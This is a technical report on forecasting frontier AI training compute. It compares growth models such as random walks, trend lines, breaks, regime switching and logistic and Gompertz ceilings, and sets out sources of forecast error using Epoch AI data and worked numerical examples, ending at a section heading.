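# Growth-model choice and parameter error in forecasts of frontier AI training compute

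## Training compute and the sources of forecast error

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the largest models, it has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year since about 2010. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so forecasters of AI progress tend to start from compute. The European Union's AI Act also uses compute, setting a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models that may pose systemic risks. Someone planning safety research may want to know when training runs will reach a thousand times that level, and whether the research will be ready by then.

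A forecast of training compute fits a growth model to data on past AI models and runs it forward. A growth model is a mathematical rule, usually with a random part, for how compute changes over time. The forecast can be wrong because the growth model is wrong, because its parameters were estimated from too little data, or because the data contains errors. Growth may also have a random element that would remain even if a forecaster knew everything else exactly. Judging a compute forecast mostly means estimating how much error each source contributes, and in particular whether choosing the wrong growth model causes more error than misestimating its parameters.

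### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers held in a computer's format for decimals. FLOP here is a count of operations, while FLOP per second, which chip makers quote, is a speed. Developers seldom publish the count for their largest models, so outsiders estimate it. Most of the estimates that forecasters use come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development.

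One method, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* prefers where the details exist, starts from the size of the model and the amount of data. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through the model costs 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

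C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. Some models, called mixtures of experts, switch on only part of the network for each token, and for those N covers only the active part.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak computing speed that a training run achieves. It is typically between 30% and 50% in large runs, because chips are idle for part of the time until data arrives from memory or from other chips.

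Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, is documented well enough to estimate its training compute by both methods. Epoch AI's *Records* calculates 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP from the model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. The hardware method gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 1,720,320 chip-hours, a peak of about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 40%. The two estimates differ by 9%, which is about as close as they get for a recent model.

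When a developer discloses neither set of details, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from performance. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then reads off the compute that matches the undocumented model's score. Epoch AI tested this by hiding models whose compute it knew, and the inferred figures were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ against a true value of 1.0 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, which now make up much of the field, because they spend extra computation while answering.

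Compute totals also depend on conventions about what to count. Epoch AI does not adjust for numerical precision, so a switch to a coarser format, which lets a chip do more operations per second, appears as growth in compute. The usual figure covers the final training run and leaves out the experiments that led up to it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 in the final run but probably more once experiments are included. The article also points out that when a large model generates training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the small model's total.

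### Growth on a log scale

Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and training GPT-4, released three years later, took about 2 × 10²⁵. GPT-3's value would be barely visible next to GPT-4's on a linear axis, so forecasters use the base-10 logarithm of compute, which is about 23.5 for GPT-3 and 25.3 for GPT-4. Each unit on this scale is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.

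Constant percentage growth is a straight line on a base-10 log scale, so a forecaster can fit it with ordinary linear methods. Errors are also easier to handle, because an overestimate and an underestimate by a factor of three are both off by about 0.48 on that scale.

If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, it gains log₁₀ g orders of magnitude a year and doubles every 12 × log₁₀ 2 / log₁₀ g months.

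| Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 4× | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 20 months |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| 6× | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 15 months |

The rows differ little over one year but much more over five, when growth of 4× a year multiplies compute by 1,024 and growth of 5× a year multiplies it by 3,125.

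### Epoch AI's database

Nearly all of this work relies on Epoch AI's public database of AI models, which began as the dataset for a 2022 paper on compute trends. In November 2026 it held 3,731 models, and 1,429 of them (38%) had a figure for training compute. Staff find models through literature reviews, news, benchmark tables and an automated weekly search. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010. Prominent releases are added within days, but lesser ones can take months, so data for the most recent period are always provisional.

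Compute trends usually rest on a subset of "notable" models, chosen by criteria such as citations, cost, number of users or state-of-the-art results. Even in this subset, compute values are often missing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable base models for 2023, but compute was known for only 44.

Epoch AI labels each record by the accuracy of its estimate, with a 90% interval that spans a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative record, because the estimate rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and the running time. Taken literally, the label would put GPT-4 between 7 × 10²³ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The upper end exceeds the largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates, which took place two years after GPT-4's, so the real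 uncertainty about GPT-4 is surely narrower. The labels are coarse, and a forecaster should probably not use them unadjusted in a model. Still, an error of a factor of two or three in a single estimate for a closed model would not be unusual.

### Which models count as the frontier

A frontier model is one of the largest by training compute at the time of its release. Forecasters have used several cutoffs for this group, and the measured growth rate depends on the cutoff.

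The most common rule is the running top ten, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest when it was released. Epoch AI adopted this rule in a May 2024 study and found that training compute grew 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9× to 5.7×. Its earlier rule included any model at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of a two-year window. On the same data, that rule gave 3.7× a year. Over five years, the difference between these rates compounds to a factor of six.

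The exact cut-off matters much less. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, and the growth rate stayed between 5.15× and 5.44×. That is reassuring, since its own pages define the frontier differently. *Records* uses the top five, while *AI models*, the database's front page, uses the top ten. Here, "frontier" means the top ten unless otherwise stated.

Other analysts define the frontier by how close a model's compute is to the record. In a 2023 analysis described by Epoch AI, Andrew Lohn kept models within 10% of the previous record holder's compute. Epoch AI's 2025 report on compute thresholds uses a far looser test despite the similar wording, counting a model as near the frontier if it used more than 10% of the compute of the largest run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also studies thresholds that move with the largest run, because a fixed threshold includes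 more models as compute grows. One unusual model can distort a frontier tied to the record. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that spent most of their compute on simulated games, distort even the top ten. Including them lowers Epoch AI's estimate of growth since 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3× a year.

The simplest series is the running maximum, the largest training run to date, which Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts month by month from Epoch AI's data. It is the most direct basis for forecasting when anyone will first reach a given level of compute, but it moves in jumps and discards most of the data. Because it takes the highest of many uncertain estimates, it also tends to select overestimates, and an overestimated record stays in the series until a larger run replaces it. The running maximum also never falls, so a flagship model trained with less compute than its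 predecessor, as GPT-5 probably was, does not show up in it.

None of these definitions tracks the best-performing models. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Growth of 5× a year would have multiplied compute by more than fifty over the same period.

### The latest estimates, and the missing ones

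In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown 5× a year since 2020, based on the top five models. A summary Epoch AI published earlier that year gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for the same trend.

Estimates for individual models are patchier. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ (marked speculative) and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶. The list gives no figure for several prominent models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Epoch AI could say only that they had probably passed the threshold.

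The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary from July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It was already the largest known run in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened a forecasting question on when a run would reach 10²⁷. Growth of 5× a year would have produced a run nearly four times as large in those ten months. Either the growth of the largest runs paused, or larger runs took place and nobody outside the companies could estimate their compute. Public data are not enough to determine which, and a growth model fitted to them will show a slowdown even if growth continued.

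A developer's announcement may leave a model's training compute very uncertain, as with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI called it the company's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* adds that the chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell. The number and type of chips are two of the inputs to the hardware method, but the run's duration and utilisation must still be assumed. A six-month run uses three times as much compute as a two-month run on the same chips, and raising the assumed utilisation from 30% to 50% multiplies the estimate by another 1.7. Together, these make the estimate uncertain by a factor of five, even before accounting for the number format.

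The most systematic study of these gaps is *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), which audits the evidence behind AI forecasts as of 12 August 2026. Costa set out to forecast capability milestones from public data but concluded that the data could not support this without strong extra assumptions, and the paper explains why. His sample contained 62 systems. All 35 open-weight systems, meaning those whose trained model anyone can download, had a compute estimate. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had none, including every closed model in the sample released in 2026.

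Costa also checked how often compute and capability figures exist for the same model. He measured capability by the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had measured this for 26 of the systems, all of them closed. Only seven systems had both figures, so a forecaster converting compute into capability has just seven data points, and they cluster in time.

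Costa says he selected the sample for his intended analysis, and he lists four known systems that it omits, so "19 of 27" describes his sample, not the industry. His compute values come mostly from Epoch AI, and the audit does not independently check them. The companies know their own figures, so the gap exists only for outsiders.

His most important point for compute forecasting is that the missing values are not missing at random. Whether a compute figure exists depends on the developer, the year, and whether the model is open. If closed models are larger than open ones, as they were for most of the period, a trend fitted only to models with known compute will overweight smaller models in the most recent years and show growth slowing when it has not. Inferring compute from benchmarks or overestimating the hardware used can instead bias the trend upward. A standard confidence interval around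 the fitted line does not account for bias in either direction.

### Four kinds of error in six data points

A short invented series helps distinguish the sources of error. Suppose the largest training run in each of six years had these values, and someone in year 5 wants to forecast year 8.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log₁₀ of compute in FLOP | 23.0 | 23.8 | 24.3 | 25.2 | 25.8 | 26.0 |

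*Model uncertainty* is uncertainty about which growth model is right. One candidate is a random walk with drift, in which every shock permanently moves the level from which growth continues. Drift is the average yearly growth of the logarithm, here 3.0 / 5 = 0.60, or about 4× a year. Adding three years of drift to the last value, 26.0, gives a forecast of 27.8 for year 8. Another candidate is a trend with independent noise, in which compute scatters around a fixed line. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.63 and stands at 26.25 in year 5, so under this model the last value is a temporary dip and the forecast for year 8 is 28.1. The growth rates are nearly the same, but the forecasts differ by a factor of two because only the random walk carries the low year 5 value forward.

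*Parameter error* is the error from estimating a model's parameters on limited data. If the random walk is correct, the average of the yearly steps estimates its drift. The five steps, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so the standard error of the average is 0.27 / √5, or about 0.12. Growth rates from 3.0× to 5.3× a year lie within one standard error. Over three years, the error in the drift accumulates to 0.37, a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

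*Process noise* is the randomness in future growth that would remain if the forecaster knew the model and its parameters exactly. Three more steps, each with a standard deviation of 0.27, give a combined standard deviation of 0.27 × √3, or 0.47, which is a factor of three in either direction. Under the random walk, parameter error and process noise combine to 0.60 (the square root of the sum of their squares), a factor of four.

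*Measurement error* is error in the compute values themselves. Suppose the last model used twice the estimated compute, so that its log10 value should be 26.3. The random walk then starts higher and has a higher drift, and its forecast for year 8 rises from 27.8 to 28.3, a threefold increase in compute. The fitted line gives the last model less weight, so its forecast rises by a factor of 1.9. Because the same measurement error changes the forecast more under the random walk than under the fitted line, the four kinds of error can't simply be added together.

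These sources of error are also hard to tell apart in real data. If errors are roughly normal on the log scale, even Epoch AI's most precise confidence label, a factor of 3 with 90% confidence, corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.29, which is as large as the year-to-year scatter in the invented series. A forecaster could read the low step in year 5 as a real slowdown, a random shock, or a bad estimate of one company's hardware, and six data points are too few to tell which is right. Better disclosure would reduce measurement error and more years of data would reduce parameter error, but process noise would remain.

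Someone planning safety work needs to translate these growth estimates and their errors into dates. Suppose a project must be ready before compute reaches 10²⁸ FLOP and has a lead time of three years from start to usable result. At the central growth rate of the invented series, compute reaches that level 3.3 years after year 5, so a project started in year 5 finishes with four months to spare. If the drift is one standard error higher, compute reaches that level after 2.8 years and the project is late. Under the random walk, with process noise included, the probability that the project is late is somewhat over one in three. A single growth rate of 4× a year gives the planner a date but not that probability, which is needed to weigh the disadvantages of starting early against those of being late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues,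 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, similarly advises governments to prepare for a range of possible futures rather than optimise around a point estimate. It also discourages arguing over precise probabilities, which is reasonable with so little data. But a planner who must choose a starting date is still implicitly accepting some probability of being late.

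## Candidate models of how training compute grows

The planner's chance of being late, somewhat over one in three, came from a random walk model. A straight line fitted to the same six values reaches 10²⁸ FLOP after 2.8 years, so under that model a project with a three-year lead time is more likely to be late than on time. Growth is about 4× a year in both models, but the low value in year 5 is a lasting setback only in the random walk. Other models allow the growth rate to change.

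Epoch AI has fitted three kinds of growth model to training compute: a straight line on the log scale, a line with a break, and a hyperbola. Models with random walks, growth rates that vary randomly over time, regime switching, or jumps come from finance and technology forecasting. Curves with a ceiling come from biology and from studies of how products spread. Epoch AI did not include any of these borrowed models in its comparison.

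In the equations below, y(t) is the base-10 logarithm of frontier compute in year t, T is the year the forecast is made and h is the number of years ahead. The numerical examples start from 10²⁶ FLOP, with a drift of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year (4×) and yearly noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. These parameters are taken as known, although estimating the drift from limited data would widen every interval.

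The noise figure is illustrative and may be low. Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the costs of 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* and found that costs that fell faster also fluctuated more. Extending their fitted line to growth of 4× a year gives yearly noise of about 0.47. But this extrapolates well beyond the fastest technology in their sample, DNA sequencing, and assumes that compute behaves like costs.

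### Shocks to one year, to the level and to the growth rate

The equation for a trend with independent noise is

y(t) = a + μt + e(t)

Here a is the height of the line at time zero, μ is the drift, and e(t) is a new, independent deviation each year with standard deviation σ. The median forecast is a + μ(T + h), which lies on the line regardless of where the latest model fell. The forecast variance is σ² at every horizon, so a forecast for ten years ahead is as precise as one for next year.

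This growth model would be right if budgets grew and chips improved on a steady schedule, and developers varied only in when they released a model or how much of their capacity they used. A delayed flagship would leave the frontier below the trend line for a year, and the next one would return it to the line. Errors in outsiders' compute estimates can also be temporary in this way, since a mistake about one model's hardware need not affect the estimate for the next. Epoch AI's headline growth rates are slopes of such lines.

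In a random walk with drift, each year's value starts from the previous one:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In a random walk, the yearly shock n(t) has standard deviation σ and permanently changes the level. The median forecast starts from the latest value and is y(T) + μh, with variance σ²h because the shocks add up. This model would fit a field in which each training run builds on the last. A developer that gets a large cluster a year early starts its next expansion from that larger base, and later growth doesn't make up for a year lost to a chip shortage. Farmer and Lafond found that a random walk predicted technology costs more accurately than a fixed trend did, especially over short horizons. This supports a random walk for compute only by analogy, since they studied costs.

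Between these two models lies a version with correlated shocks, which Farmer and Lafond also use:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

A shock v changes the level by v in the year it occurs and by (1 + θ)v in every later year. When θ = 0, the model is the ordinary random walk. When θ = −1, every shock disappears the following year, so the model is a trend with independent noise. When θ is positive, shocks grow in the following year, as when a surge of investment pays for clusters that open over two years. If θ is 0.5 and the yearly steps are as variable as before, the standard deviation after five years is 0.86, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary random walk.

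Farmer and Lafond's estimates of θ for individual technologies cover the whole range from −1 to 1. Their series typically had only 15 or 20 points, too few to estimate well how long shocks last. A forecaster with a decade or so of frontier compute data has the same problem.

A random walk in the logarithm of compute becomes geometric Brownian motion, a common model of asset prices, when converted back to compute. Finance formulas often write the drift of the natural logarithm as μ − σ²/2, where μ is growth in the average level. *Predictability Analysis and Prediction of Discrete Weather and Financial Time-Series Data* (2024) uses this form. The average grows faster than the median, and the gap is large when noise is large. If median compute grows 4× a year with yearly noise of 0.3, average compute grows 5.1× a year, because a few very large outcomes raise the average. After five years the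 average is 3.3 times the median. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median, partly because it doesn't require an estimate of the noise.

The growth rate may also change. In the simplest version, the growth rate g follows its own random walk:

g(t) = g(t−1) + w(t)

y(t) = y(t−1) + g(t) + n(t)

The median forecast extends the current growth rate, y(T) + g(T)h. If the rate wanders with a standard deviation of ω per square-root year, the variance in continuous time is

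σ²h + ω²h³/3

The cubic term arises because a change in the growth rate affects every later year. A change s years into the forecast applies for the remaining h − s years, so it moves the final level by h − s times its size. Squaring these effects and adding them over the forecast period gives h³/3. Farmer and Lafond note that a varying drift can easily make squared errors grow faster than the square of the horizon.

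This model suits a field where investors' willingness to invest and the supply of chips change gradually. AI chip sales are an example of how much growth rates can change. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about 6× a year (0.78 orders of magnitude) in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year (0.40 orders of magnitude) since 2024. Training runs can grow at a different rate from chip sales, because developers can change the share of their chips they use for a single run.

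A growth rate might instead return to a long-run average ḡ after a boom or a lull:

dg = κ(ḡ − g)dt + ω dW

where κ is the speed of return and dW is a small random shock. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which Delgado-Vences, Pavon-Español and Ornelas (2026), in *Parameter Estimation in Stochastic Differential Equations via Wiener Chaos Expansion*, use as a basic test case for a method intended for models such as those of biological growth. The median forecast starts at the current growth rate and bends towards the average. For example, suppose compute is growing by 0.7 a year, the long-run average is 0.6 and κ is 0.5. The model then gives 3.2 orders of magnitude over five years, whereas growth at the current rate would give 3.5. The variance at first grows faster than the horizon, then settles into growing in proportion to it.

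The table compares the standard deviations, in orders of magnitude, with ω = 0.1.

| Years ahead | Trend with independent noise | Random walk | Random walk, growth rate returns to average (κ = 0.5) | Random walk, growth rate wanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 2.06 |

If the latest value is on the trend line and growth is currently at its average rate, all three models give a median of 10²⁹ FLOP after five years. The 90% interval extends a factor of 3 either side of the median for the trend, 13 for the random walk and 34 for the wandering growth rate. The models' one-year forecasts are almost indistinguishable, so a good record at one year does little to show which model's ten-year interval is reliable.

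Published compute forecasts can be much narrower than most of these. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects the total compute used for AI with median growth of about 4.1× a year, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If that noise applies to the yearly factor, the standard deviation after five years is about 0.26 orders of magnitude with one draw for the whole forecast, but only 0.12 with a new draw each year. Total compute probably grows more smoothly than the compute of the largest training run, but either figure allows for little change in the trend.

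### Breaks, regimes and jumps

A break model fits one line before a date b and another line after it:

y(t) = a + μ₁t + e(t), before b

y(t) = a + μ₁b + δ + μ₂(t − b) + e(t), from b onwards

The drift changes from μ₁ to μ₂, and δ is any sudden change of level. With δ = 0 the lines meet, which gives a kinked exponential. The median forecast extends the latest line. The variance is still σ² at every horizon, which is right only if there are no more breaks, an odd assumption after finding one in the past.

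The clearest break in the growth of training compute came around 2010. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), the paper behind Epoch AI's database, fitted trends to 121 systems from 1952 to 2022. Compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning and every 4 to 9 months afterwards. The earlier pace is roughly what a constant budget would buy under Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density about every two years. The level of compute did not visibly jump at the break, and moving the start of the deep learning era from 2010 to 2012 barely changed the results.

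The evidence for a slowdown around 2018 is harder to interpret. Epoch AI suggests that early deep learning had a "compute overhang", in which experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so developers could scale up quickly until runs of about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and its estimate of the growth rate after the break depends on the form of the model. When the two AlphaGo systems are excluded, a kinked line gives 4.2× a year, while a line that also allows a jump in level gives 4.8×. Over five years, that difference compounds to about a factor of two.

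Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, also found that a kinked line fitted better. He included models with at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute, a much looser rule than the one Epoch AI attributes to him. He explains the slowdown by rising costs and diminishing returns, and notes that the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000.

If an overhang ran out, growth should have slowed once and then stayed steady, whereas diminishing returns should keep slowing it. The record since then favours the overhang, or at least a one-off adjustment, because growth, though perhaps slower than at its peak, has not kept falling. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Lohn's report, warned in January 2022 that the growth OpenAI measured in 2018 could not last and that a slowdown might already have begun. Its example of past growth, a 600,000-fold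 increase between a 2012 model and a 2020 model, works out at about 5.3× a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020.

A forecaster can also include a future break if there is a specific reason to expect one. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have become 1.4× longer each year and that by around 2027 they will reach about nine months, the length beyond which longer runs stop being worthwhile. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth of 5× a year would fall to about 3.6×, though developers could compensate by using more chips.

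Regime switching treats breaks as something that can happen again:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ(s) + n(t)

where the regime s is either fast or slow, and each year there is a fixed chance of switching. *Exploratory Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization with Regime-Switching Market Dynamics* (2025) models markets with two regimes in this way, and *Consistent asset modelling with random coefficients and switches between regimes* (2024) also lets the amount of noise differ between regimes. In AI, the regimes might be investment booms and the "AI winters" when funding dried up.

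Suppose compute grows by 0.8 orders of magnitude a year in the fast regime and 0.4 in the slow one, with a 20% chance of switching regimes before each year. If it starts in the fast regime, compute grows by an average of 3.3 orders of magnitude over five years, compared with 4.0 if that regime were certain to last. The fast regime has a one-in-three chance of lasting all five years. Uncertainty about future regimes doubles the variance of the random walk, which raises the standard deviation of five-year growth from 0.67 to 0.95 orders of magnitude. Over much longer periods, the variance again grows in proportion to the horizon.

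The main obstacle to using this model for compute is estimating the switching probability. Since 1952 the trend has clearly changed once, around 2010, and a second change, around 2018, is disputed. An estimate based on two events would be little better than a guess.

Jumps are rare large shocks to the level, added to a random walk:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t) + J(t)

Jumps arrive at an average rate of λ a year, and J(t) is the total effect of any that arrive in year t. If jump sizes have mean m and standard deviation s, the forecast variance at horizon h is h(σ² + λ(m² + s²)). The variance grows linearly with the horizon, as in the ordinary random walk, but extreme outcomes are more common. The median forecast is still y(T) + μh if upward and downward jumps are equally likely and similar in size. If jumps arrive on average once every five years and typically change compute by a factor of five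 (m = 0, s = 0.7), the standard deviation after five years is 0.97. In 37% of cases, no jump occurs in those five years and compute follows an ordinary random walk.

*Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) uses jumps to represent events such as the 2006 breakthroughs in deep learning and the critical Lighthill report of 1973, after which British AI funding collapsed. Gries and Naudé trace the technique to Robert Merton's 1976 work on asset prices. Their model describes the profit a developer might expect from artificial general intelligence, and they don't fit it to compute data.

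It is probably better to exclude AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, or to treat them as one-year deviations, than to model them as jumps in the compute record. A jump in this model is permanent, and the frontier did not continue growing from AlphaGo's level.

Including jumps in a model can also change its estimate of ordinary volatility. *Bayesian Inference of Geometric Brownian Motion* (2025) fitted market data from 2009 to 2014 and found that a few sharp dips inflated this estimate when the model had no jumps. Adding jumps lowered the estimate and narrowed the interval around the fitted path. But the fitted chance of a jump was 0.36 per trading day, or about 90 jumps a year, so the jump term was not describing rare events. With far fewer data points on compute, it would be hard to avoid confusing jumps with ordinary volatility in the same way.

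### Growth that speeds up or slows down with scale

In the models so far, growth does not depend on how large training runs already are. A simple way to add this is an equation from epidemic modelling, given in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026):

dC/dt = rCᵖ

where C is compute and r sets the pace. With p = 1, growth is exponential. With p below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as compute rises. At p = 0.95, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the growth rate by 11%, and the example gains 2.6 orders of magnitude in five years instead of 3.0. One reason to expect such a slowdown is that larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase adds about a year, though this applies mainly to a company's total stock of compute and not to the size of its training runs.

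The epidemic models stop at p = 1. With p above 1, growth is hyperbolic, which on the log scale means

y(t) = c − b log₁₀(t* − t) + e(t)

Here c sets the level, b = 1/(p − 1), and t* is the date at which compute would become infinite. No real quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbola can describe only part of the record. If compute now grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and t* is ten years away, p is only 1.07, but within five years the growth rate doubles and compute gains 4.2 orders of magnitude. The variance around the curve is constant, as for a straight line, but a small error in t* greatly changes the median forecast for dates near it.

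Hyperbolic growth could happen if better AI attracted the money for still larger training runs, or helped to design better chips. A smoothly accelerating curve might also produce the speed-up around 2010. Epoch AI's fits give little support for hyperbolic growth in the recent period. A hyperbola fit the top ten models clearly worse than a plain exponential did, but the data for notable models overall could not rule out an acceleration.

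A logistic curve has a ceiling, L:

dC/dt = kC(1 − C/L)

At first, compute grows exponentially at rate k. The term in brackets then reduces growth, which falls to half its original rate when compute reaches half the ceiling. The median forecast on the log scale is

y(t) = log₁₀ L − log₁₀(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date at which compute reaches half the ceiling. If L is known, the interval narrows as the curve flattens and upward shocks run into the limit. If L is unknown, as it normally is, uncertainty about the ceiling dominates. A logistic curve suits a limit that has little effect until compute gets close to it, such as a fixed supply of electric power.

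A Gompertz curve also has a ceiling, but growth slows from the start:

y(t) = log₁₀ L − A e^(−βt)

A is the distance to the ceiling at time zero, in orders of magnitude, and β is the rate at which that distance shrinks. The yearly growth of log compute is β times the remaining distance, which would make sense if each order of magnitude were harder to finance than the last. With initial growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and β = 0.1, the ceiling is six orders of magnitude away, and compute grows by 2.4 orders of magnitude in five years. Shocks to the level fade, because compute grows more slowly after an upward shock and faster after a downward one. With yearly noise of 0.3, the standard deviation after five years is about 0.53, compared with 0.67 for a random walk.

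The yearly growth factor of a Gompertz curve falls throughout, so past growth gives some information about the curve's ceiling, though not much. Epoch AI estimates that frontier compute grew 6.9× a year from 2010 to mid-2020, and that the compute of the top language models grew 5.0× a year from then until May 2024, with an interval of 3.1× to 7.3×. If these are treated as one series, with about seven years between the midpoints of the two periods, the central estimates put the ceiling about 28 orders of magnitude above the 2022 frontier, far enough away for a planner to ignore. The low end of the interval puts it less than seven orders of magnitude away, which a planner could not ignore. At the high end, growth did not slow at all, so the data imply no ceiling.

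### Why early data hardly show a logistic ceiling

On a logistic curve, the ratio of compute to what pure exponential growth would have produced is exactly 1 − C/L, where C is compute and L is its ceiling. The table, which assumes initial growth of 4× a year, shows that the effect is small until compute gets close to the ceiling.

| Compute as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate at that point | Shortfall from exponential growth, in orders of magnitude |
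|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.99× | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 3.9× | 0.004 |
| 10% | 3.5× | 0.05 |
| 50% | 2.0× | 0.30 |
| 90% | 1.1× | 1.00 |

The shortfall stays below a single year's noise of 0.3 until compute reaches half the ceiling. At this growth rate, compute takes 3.3 years to go from 1% to 50% of the ceiling, and 1.6 years to go from 10% to 50%. A forecaster would have perhaps one or two new flagship models from which to detect the change.

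Suppose training compute is at 10²⁶ FLOP, and one forecaster expects a ceiling of 10²⁸ FLOP while another expects 10³⁰. Their curves currently differ by 1%. With independent noise of 0.3 orders of magnitude in each observation, it would take nearly 5,000 observations at this level for that difference to equal one standard error. Five years later, the two forecasts differ tenfold, at about 9 × 10²⁷ and 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

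Three noise-free values would determine a logistic curve, but Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that this works only if the process really is logistic. They describe a family of S-shaped curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half the ceiling, then start to slow. Before they slow, curves with different ceilings can be identical, so even unlimited noise-free data from that period could not distinguish them. They say that choosing a logistic curve because its ceiling is easy to estimate gives "spurious certainty". Information about the ceiling then has to come from outside the compute series, for example from limits on chips, power or money.

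Studies of fitted S-curves also find that the ceiling is hard to estimate before growth levels off. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) estimated a logistic ceiling from the early and middle parts of the curve and obtained an extremely wide confidence region. The estimates also tend to place the ceiling too low and too early. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, especially when the data are noisy, and advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues found a similar bias in a simulated epidemic, where the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real turning point arrived.

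Data from late in the curve are much more informative about its ceiling. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fitted a logistic curve to cumulative US oil production from conventional methods, with data covering 85% of the curve, and put the uncertainty in the ceiling at ±2.8% with 95% confidence. That precision holds only if the curve is logistic and production methods stay the same. Sandberg and colleagues describe a long series of failed predictions that world oil production was about to peak, many based on similar curves.

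*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons and predicts that AI capabilities will plateau in the near future. The S-curve fits better than METR's exponential, although the paper acknowledges that the comparison is not rigorous because its model has more parameters. It places one turning point just after the release of OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and the other, for reasoning abilities, shortly after the end of the data. Fitted turning points tend to land near the date of the forecast even when the real one is far off, so this is weak evidence for a plateau in capabilities and even weaker evidence for one in training compute.

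## How parameter error arises and grows with the horizon

Even when a growth model has no ceiling or break, a forecaster must estimate its growth rate from past AI models. The standard deviations given so far for the trend line and the random walk leave out the error in that estimate. Published growth rates usually come with a confidence interval meant to show how precisely the data determine the rate, but for training compute these intervals are probably too narrow. An error in the rate compounds with every year of the forecast.

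### From a fitted line to an interval

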